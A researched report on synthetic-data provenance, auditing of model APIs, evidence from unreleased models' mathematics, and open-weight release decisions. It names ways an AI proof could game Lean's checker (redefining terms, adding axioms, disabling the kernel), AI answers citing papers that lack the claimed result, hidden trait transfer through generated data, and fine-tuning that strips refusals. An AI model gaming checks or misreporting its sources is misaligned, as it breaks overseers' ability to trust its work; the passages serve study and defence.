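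The producer's terms may restrict what later users can do. In 2023 OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from developing models that compete with its own. Taori and colleagues cited this prohibition, LLaMA's non-commercial licence and their own lack of adequate safety measures as reasons for banning commercial use of Alpaca. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group's account on GitHub, licensed the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use.

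Terms of use are a contract between a developer and its customers, so it is less clear whether they bind a stranger who downloads the data later. But a dataset's own licence applies to everyone who relies on it. Open-weight models can also have terms for their outputs, such as the naming rule in the Llama 4 licence. Terms change, so people who generate data should save the version in force on the day they generate it. Closed developers base their complaints about distillation partly on their terms of use.

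Users can know where data came from without knowing whether it is good. Armstrong tested this by retraining a small Qwen model on its own writing three times, keeping half of the texts each time. One rule kept texts that a source detector could not easily assign to a known model, and another kept texts that were predictable to a separate model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 7.4 points per round under the first rule and 7.5 under the second. With five runs per rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit.

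### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. It occurred when the model that wrote the data (the teacher) and the model that trained on it (the student) had the same base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models:

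1. They told the teacher to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these numbers.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student 100 times each.

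In one test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the data contained no text about wolves for a filter to remove.

One hypothesis is that a model's weights tie unrelated tokens together, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" slightly more likely. A student with the same weights has the same ties, so it can learn the preference for owls from the numbers. Another team found that the effect depends on the few places where the teacher's favourite animal changes which digit comes next. When the student's training skipped these places, the effect disappeared.

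Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original table of weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) *BA*.

Here *α* sets the strength of the addition, and the rank *r* limits how complex it can be. The wolf preference reached 50.4% at rank 32, but only 9.1% at rank 4 and 22.0% at rank 256. Subliminal learning disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights directly, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

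The system prompt mattered just as much. The students in the wolf test had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Without that prompt, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. A rank-8 student trained and tested with the words "You are ChatGPT" reached 97.9%, but fell to 0.9% when tested with the Qwen prompt.

These results make subliminal learning a weaker threat than the original finding suggested, at least for developers who train all the weights. But commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Outsiders will be unable to repeat those experiments after 6 January 2027, when OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, even from existing customers. It will shut down both models eight days later.

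This is a practical reason to record the teacher's base model. AMD trained Instella from scratch, so the mathematics problems that a Qwen model helped write are unlikely to have passed on traits in this way. A company that fine-tunes a Qwen model on another Qwen model's output has more reason to test for inherited traits.

### Attribution from text alone

When there is no record of which model wrote a text, researchers can try to identify the model from the text's style. Armstrong trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs that each of seven models used, then had other models rewrite the texts in four ways.

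| Version of the text | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Rewritten to make detection harder | 46.9% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Random guessing among seven models would be right about 14% of the time. A more sophisticated classifier scored even lower, 9.4%, on the last kind of rewriting. Training on rewritten examples raised accuracy above 99%, but accuracy fell to 83.4% for style rewriting when the training examples covered only the other three kinds. An investigator rarely knows whether or how a text has been rewritten.

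The classifier also made confident errors. Armstrong tested a version that could give no answer when several models seemed possible. After the style rewriting, it still gave a single wrong source for 41% of the texts, and for 86% of those from the worst-affected model.

Telling machine text from human text was much easier, and the classifier still did it almost perfectly after every rewrite. However, the human examples were paragraphs from company filings and the machine examples were summaries, so the classifier may have learned to tell filings from summaries.

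Sampling settings also affect detection. When OpenAI released the GPT-2 dataset, its detectors were right about 95% of the time on text where each token was sampled from the 40 most likely, but only between the mid-70s and high 80s on text sampled without that limit. Even 95% is too low for most uses. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each group. It flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags are false. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

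A text's style can therefore suggest which model wrote it when there are only a few candidates and nobody has edited the text. Style is poor evidence for naming a model in a provenance record, and even weaker evidence for accusing a student of using AI.

### Services that run a different model

A record can also be false without its author knowing. Some companies resell access to closed models in countries where the developers do not sell it, or at lower prices. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. Journals or peer-reviewed conferences had accepted most of these papers. The study began with 92 projects that called a language model through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, and at least 21 had used a shadow API.

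Zhang and colleagues then fingerprinted 24 model offerings from three of the services by asking specially chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs.

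A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence that the service substituted that model, but doesn't prove it, and poor answers could also come from unreliable software. The measurements don't directly cover the other 14 services. Still, a gap of almost 47 points is large enough to make a paper's conclusions about "Gemini" worthless. Nobody can fully check the older results, since four of the 17 services have closed.

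Replacing every answer is a crude form of substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) set out the general problem: an auditor who sees only text must catch a dishonest service without accusing an honest one, even if the dishonest one takes countermeasures. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each reply is to it:

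*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

For each token in the reply, *s* is the negative log of the probability that the advertised model gives it. *H* and *σ*² are the mean and variance *s* would have if that model had picked the token. Genuine replies should have a *z* near 0, and only about one in 740 should have a *z* above 3.

Honest services use different temperatures, system prompts and other settings, which can make all their replies look unusual. *API-TAIL* therefore first finds the temperature at which the *z* values of the whole batch average closest to zero. Replies from a different model tend to stand out even after this adjustment. The test then counts the replies with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest set-ups normally produce.

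With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 services that the researchers considered honest. They also built batches in which another model had supplied about 10% of the replies. The test caught at least 69% of these batches in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. It did badly when the substitute closely resembled the original. In one combination, with Qwen3.6-27B on Alibaba's own platform substituted for Qwen3.8-27B, the test caught none of the batches when the substitute supplied 10% of the replies, and 7% when it supplied a quarter.

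Each audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees, so researchers can afford to run one before a large study. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the audit can't be used for Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. For closed models that display summaries of their reasoning, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking those summaries, because tests based only on answers or style are easy to evade. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluated special hardware that can certify which model it is running. This could give much stronger evidence, but the service has to install the hardware.

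All these tests cover only the period when the auditor sends requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service that passes today may use a different model tomorrow.

### Models offered under a pseudonym

Developers sometimes hide a model's identity, for example so that its name does not influence people's reactions. On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, which did not say who had made it. According to 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, the researcher Ben Davis published an investigation the next day. Davis was "99% sure" that the model belonged to Z.ai's GLM series.

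His best evidence was the service's token counts. Different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of pieces. For 25 prompts, Ox Alpha's count was always 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's, probably because of hidden text around each prompt. For four test videos, its counts were identical to those of GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model. Ox Alpha also refused audio in the same way and used emoji about as often as GLM and Qwen models, while Claude and GPT-5.6 used almost none.

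Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Davis had identified the right family but overestimated the model's size. From its speed, he had guessed that it was about as large as GLM-5V-Turbo, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

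Token counts can mislead even about the model family, because developers borrow tokenizers. AMD's first Instella model uses Ai2's tokenizer, so token counts could not distinguish it from an OLMo model with the same tokenizer. The counts were convincing for Ox Alpha because the video and audio evidence supported them.

Ox Alpha was a closed model from an undisclosed developer on 22 August, but has been open-weight since 26 August. The record of a dataset generated with it on 22 August should keep the pseudonym and the date alongside the model's later name, in case Z.ai, the developer, changed the weights between the preview and the release.

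### A minimum provenance record

People who generate data can make this guesswork unnecessary by recording how they did it. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, use a simple example to show why nobody can reconstruct that record afterwards. Suppose two different source documents could have led to the same generated text, and the stored file contains only the text. If an investigator later finds a fault in one of the documents, no analysis of the file can show whether the text came from that document.

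Chang and Zhu propose a minimum record for synthetic data. The table combines it with recommendations from three other works of 2026.

| What to record | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's full name and dated version, and the service or file that supplied it | Look up its status and terms, and judge whether the name is reliable |
| The prompt, the settings and the date | Repeat the generation, or explain why the result differs |
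| The source document or starting example, with its version | Separate a mistake in the source from one the model added |
| The versions of the code and of any other software | Find items that a faulty version affected |
| The rules for keeping or rejecting items, with the scores | See how selection changed the data |
| A hash of each item (a short code that changes if the item does) and a fixed list of the items in each release | Confirm that two people have the same data |
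| The training runs that used each list, and their outputs | Find the data that could have caused a behaviour |

*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording a source's version separately from the model's, because either can change without the other. For example, a journal might correct an article after a model has extracted a number from it. The row about selection matters because people usually generate more than they keep. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for making synthetic data, says that rejected examples and scores are often as useful during development as the final items. For agents, it recommends keeping every search and intermediate step.

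Even careful teams can fail to record exactly which models produced their own data. Chang and Zhu examined their collection of synthetic Japanese speech, which imitates staff handing over patients or residents at the end of a shift. All 113 recordings in the sample had a transcript and a checklist of facts. But the team had listed the generating models under undated names, so they could not say exactly which models had written the material. One of the prompts for checking the data also had no version number.

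Software can do much of the recording. *CuratorKIT* (2026) presents a tool that attaches the model's identifier and other details to each generated item and keeps answers it could not process. Such a tool can't verify that a service runs the model it names, so researchers still need to test unfamiliar services.

Chang and Zhu acknowledge that even a complete record shows only which data could have given a model some habit. To find out whether it did, researchers have to retrain the model without that data or estimate its influence in some other way.

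## What can be learned from the outputs of an unreleased model

A provenance record is much less useful when nobody outside the company can run the model it names. Developers now publish a lot of mathematics from such models. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, and *Turing Agent* (2026) cites the collection. A reader of one of these proofs might conclude that the theorem is true, and also that the model can prove such theorems reliably, cheaply and without help. Anyone with the right software can check the theorem, but most of the information needed to judge the model is available only to the developer.

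Like closed models in Michaelov and colleagues' framework, unreleased models can be used only to show that something is possible and to supply answers for others to verify.

### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The user first writes the theorem in formal notation, for example

theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)),

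which means that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every natural number *n*. The user then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The verdict does not depend on who wrote the file, so readers who run the checker need not trust the model or its developer.

Outsiders who check a Lean proof still need to guard against cheating. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom list several possible tricks: redefining a word in the theorem to make the theorem trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or turning off the kernel's check. Their benchmark therefore uses a program called Comparator, which holds its own copy of the theorem, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the entire proof through the kernel.

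A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a carelessly written theorem might be true only for that reason. The original problem can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent's work on a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning of density and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third.

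A Lean file doesn't show how the model found the proof. The file would pass Lean's check whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its thousandth, and whether or not a mathematician supplied the main idea.

### Ten successes out of how many?

Suppose a company publishes ten correct proofs written by its unreleased model. If the model attempted ten problems once each, its success rate was 100%. If it attempted a thousand, the rate was 1%. The public would see the same ten proofs in both cases. At $200 per attempt, each published proof would cost the company $200 in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

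Repeated attempts at one problem can hide just as much. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Lean makes it easy to pick out the attempt that worked. A company that can pay for 100 attempts may well get a proof, while a customer who tries once will almost certainly fail.

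Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint, from a 2026 lecture, that "Successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also objected that companies often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance, and that it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

### First Proof: the February pilot

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. For the pilot in February 2026, eleven mathematicians chose ten questions that they had already answered in about five pages each. They posted the questions but kept the answers encrypted until 13 February so that models could not look them up (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could take part with any model. The organisers did not formally grade the answers or check how much human help the models had.

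The companies did far better than everyone else. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests, and that outside groups solved one more by making several public models work together. An internal OpenAI model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent six, together covering as many as eight different problems. There was no official grading, so the counts vary, and Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* puts the total at "at least six".

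This gap could be due to better models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help. OpenAI's account suggests that its result had several causes. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says it used a model that was still in training. An early version solved two problems and later versions solved at least three more, so the "internal model" was a series of checkpoints. Employees sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. It also initially thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but later concluded that it was wrong.

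Google said that its method involved no human intervention. Outsiders had no way to check this.

### First Proof: public models only

For the second round, the organisers decided to run every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *First Proof Second Batch*:

- The system could use only models that any member of the public could access by 28 May 2026.
- It received ten problems and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input.
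- It had to record how many tokens it used.
- First Proof could publish its code, logs and answers.

The organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models, according to Harvard FAS. They wanted to know exactly what prompts and human help each system had received, and to inform people about models they could use. Excluding the internal models made the results much easier to interpret, but it also meant the second round could not explain the companies' lead in February.

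Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two. About 30 specialists judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

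Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil passed seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five, judging by the organisers' later comparison. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ranges of six to seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT because some answers were borderline. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, ChatGPT's cost $117 and UCLA's harness cost $4,799. Technical faults spoiled part of Princeton's run.

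These scores do not show how often AI can solve a typical research problem. Before the test, the organisers tried the problems on several weaker public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. They also dropped two candidates that turned out to follow quickly from published results. The ten problems were therefore harder for AI than a random selection would have been.

The referees could also see how the systems failed. Answers often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One system, however, solved a problem about random processes using a new approach that impressed the referees.

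For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the entrants, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports all five scores:

| System | Main models | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and other closed models | 9 |
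| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege left five problems blank, which cost it nothing under the new marking. At least one system solved each of the ten problems.

First Proof (2026) concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than on general tests. This is plausible, since Humanize cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. But Humanize was the only open-weight entrant, and MerLean's result shows that a harness can do worse than the model inside it. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

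### Astra before and after its release

Outsiders saw proofs by OpenAI's Astra before they could use the model. On 1 August 2026 the company announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, including a better upper bound on how tightly spheres can be packed in high dimensions and solutions to three problems of Erdős. OpenAI credited "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The model found the arguments, people used it to write the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Anyone could therefore check the proofs immediately, but outsiders needed OpenAI's permission to try the model on another problem.

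OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold. The wording suggests a total for all ten solutions, although Willison (2026) took it to mean $2,000 each. Astra turned out to cost nearly twice as much per token as Sol, so the same work would have cost a customer up to about $4,000. Willison also noticed that OpenAI gave no figure for problems it had spent money on but not solved. OpenAI described the ten as "a selection", so the total number of successes is uncertain too.

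About five weeks later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), published on 8 September, dates the release to that week. A few organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers followed over the next few days. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, but did not say whether the version on sale was the one that had found the August proofs. OpenAI could have trained the model further in between, or given the internal version more computing time.

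Customers can't settle this by asking GPT-6 Astra to prove the ten results again. The solutions have been online since August, so a correct answer might come from a web search or later training data. The model might also fail by chance.

New problems are a better test of what the model can do. First Proof is one such test. In another, Adamczewski and Bloom tried a pre-release version on open Erdős problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested GPT models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. They started with two weaker models, then gave the conjectures those models hadn't solved to GPT-6 Astra Pro, a more expensive version.

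| Test | Version of Astra | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third round | Released | 10 with short, unpublished human proofs | 7 solved |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Pre-release | 68 important open problems | 2 solved, at one attempt each |
| Jenne and colleagues | Released, "Pro" | 92 conjectures left over from weaker models | 17 proposed answers |

The success rates range from 3% to 70%, mainly because the problems differ in difficulty. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones that were still open after the August announcement. First Proof's problems all had known proofs of at most 12 pages. The 17 answers in the last row may not all be correct, because another copy of the model checked them and no experts did.

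Adamczewski and Bloom also count the failures, which the August announcement did not. Each attempt had a budget of $300, so the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought the total to five solved problems and the cost to over $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three. It made 172 failed attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems. The five proofs alone would have given a very different impression of the model. The test may underestimate Astra, because the model had to write every proof in Lean and could have found some arguments that it failed to formalise.

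Once people outside OpenAI could run Astra, they could also measure how much its results depended on the software around it, which they could not have done in August. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch page gives the higher figure.

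### Borrowed ideas

Soon after the August announcement, mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes both cases. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, but presented it as new. He said this was effectively plagiarism. The other result showed that some groups, in the algebraic sense, lack a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge said its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019.

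OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, but it changed this wording after the complaints. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, and blamed the publicity around it.

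The missing citations affect what the proofs tell us about the model, though they don't make the proofs wrong. If a proof's main idea came from a recent paper, the model was good at finding and combining existing work, which is valuable but different from inventing the idea. A co-author of the 2019 paper nevertheless called the step in the soficity proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

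Public models have the same fault. In First Proof's second round, two systems reused a mathematician's argument, including his labels for the parts of a diagram, without citing the paper it came from. In the third round, referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

An unpublished idea is harder to trace. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they give for a fluid becomes infinite. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the company's. Lean's certification of the proof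 does not help settle this dispute, but the model's complete prompts and logs might.

### The unit-distance and Riemann proofs

In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI found the disproof while testing an unreleased model. Although the public could not run the model, mathematicians could use the result. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers by outside researchers that followed from it, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture for the real numbers.

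Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic uses the name "Claude" for both its public and internal models, so the name alone does not show whether the public could have run the version he used. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what an expert and Claude can do together, but not how Claude would have done alone.

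Alpöge had named the exact model, Claude Fable 5, used for an earlier result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, so Adamczewski and Bloom could include it in their test. Working alone on a fixed budget, it solved none of the 68 problems. A model can therefore contribute to a famous discovery and still fail at almost every comparable problem under those conditions.

### Disclosures that would close the gap

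A developer that wants its proofs to count as evidence of a model's ability could publish:

- **The exact version of the model**, and whether customers can use it.
- **Every problem it tried**, preferably in a list posted before the work began.
- **The number of attempts at each problem**, and how staff chose which answers to publish.
- **The full cost**, including failed attempts, with the prices used to calculate it.
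- **All prompts and transcripts**, including every hint from a person.
- **The tools the model used**, such as web search or other models.
- **The formal statement of each theorem**, and the name of a mathematician who compared it with the original problem.
- **The sources of the main ideas**, after specialists have had time to look for earlier work.

In August, OpenAI released the Lean files, a cost estimate, and a narration of the model's thinking for each result. The most important omission was a list of failures. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October cover 372 groups of related results. They are strong evidence that the model can do a wide range of mathematics, but outsiders can't calculate its success rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

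Outsiders would still have to trust that the list was complete. They can avoid this by choosing the problems and running the model themselves. In the spring, Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof said his team would need to run any model that was not public "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing". A company could allow such a test before releasing a model. The result would be good evidence about that version, but nobody could repeat the test later if the company kept the model private or changed it before release.

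## How developers decide whether and when to publish weights

A company can decide later to publish a private model's weights, but it cannot reverse that decision once they are published. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish. Each developer therefore makes its own rules, and some do far more testing than others.

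### The steps of a release decision

A careful developer goes through five steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do, especially in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, and compare the results with limits that the company set in advance. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would and repeat the tests, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals.
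3. They give selected partners early access, to look for problems or to prepare defences.
4. The company chooses a licence.
5. It publishes the weights.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Before publication, it can postpone the release, retrain the model, or cut off partners who use the model on the developer's servers. Partners who receive a copy of the weights are a greater risk, since one leak has the same effect as publication. After publication, the developer can delete the download page, but this does not remove the copies people already have. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's large open-weight model, at one point showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

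A licence does little to stop misuse once the weights are published. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

Developers don't always complete the checks, or show their results, before they publish. Meta released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. For Muse Spark Open in October 2026, Meta announced that the model met the framework's thresholds and put results in the model card, but said the full evaluation report would come later. Outsiders could use that report to check the decision only after the weights were public and nobody could reverse the release.

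### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI worried in 2019 that people would misuse GPT-2, for instance to write disinformation, spam or phishing messages. It therefore released the model's four sizes one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1,558 million in November. The smaller versions wrote less convincingly, so OpenAI could start with those and watch how people used each one before releasing the next.

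In August, OpenAI reported that four research institutions were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased largest one. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI also published a standard legal agreement that other organisations could use to share unreleased models for non-commercial purposes.

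Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, so the readers did not see the model's typical output. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small difference between the two larger versions had made it more inclined to publish the largest.

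A weakness of this reasoning is that a developer can make every step look small by releasing a model in enough steps. OpenAI compared the largest model with one it had published three months earlier, and the increase was 0.19 points. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the increase was 0.84 points.

The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" by real users. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

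OpenAI was also losing control of the timing. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face and a team from Ai2 and the University of Washington adopted staged release themselves, and in August nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. By November others had published larger ones, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

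OpenAI had concluded in August that staged release combined with sharing models among partners would probably become a foundation of responsible publication. The experience supports sharing with partners better than it supports staged release, because the partners produced findings that OpenAI could use. The absence of visible misuse could mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never much use to spammers.

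### gpt-oss: testing the worst case

OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. It had postponed the release that summer, citing safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

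*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. The assumed attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI continued the model's training with its own reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding the model for answering harmful requests brought refusals close to 0% without making it worse at difficult science questions. For biology, OpenAI also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

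The first result shows why testing only the released version is not enough. On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

The altered model was less impressive in most other respects. OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below "High", and the altered model beat o3 on only one of four biology tests, by a single point. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every exercise in a simulated computer network. Wallace and colleagues attribute these failures to general faults such as poor time management.

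OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in any of these areas. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competitors for harm. The competitors' true abilities were probably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss's lead was probably smaller than it looked. The argument that gpt-oss could not reach "High" is weaker, because the team had little training data and used simple tools, and a real attacker can combine published weights with better tools that appear years later.

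OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets to about half their size before training, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. The *Deep Ignorance* team removed the relevant documents altogether and found a much larger effect, so halving the data may be too little.

Wallace and colleagues warn developers against considering only how much each release adds. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open-weight model has 80, and every developer considers it acceptable to publish a model up to 3 points better than the last. Each release can stay within that margin, yet the seventh can reach 101 points. A limit on the model's absolute ability would have prevented that release.

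### GLM-5.3: a delay of two weeks

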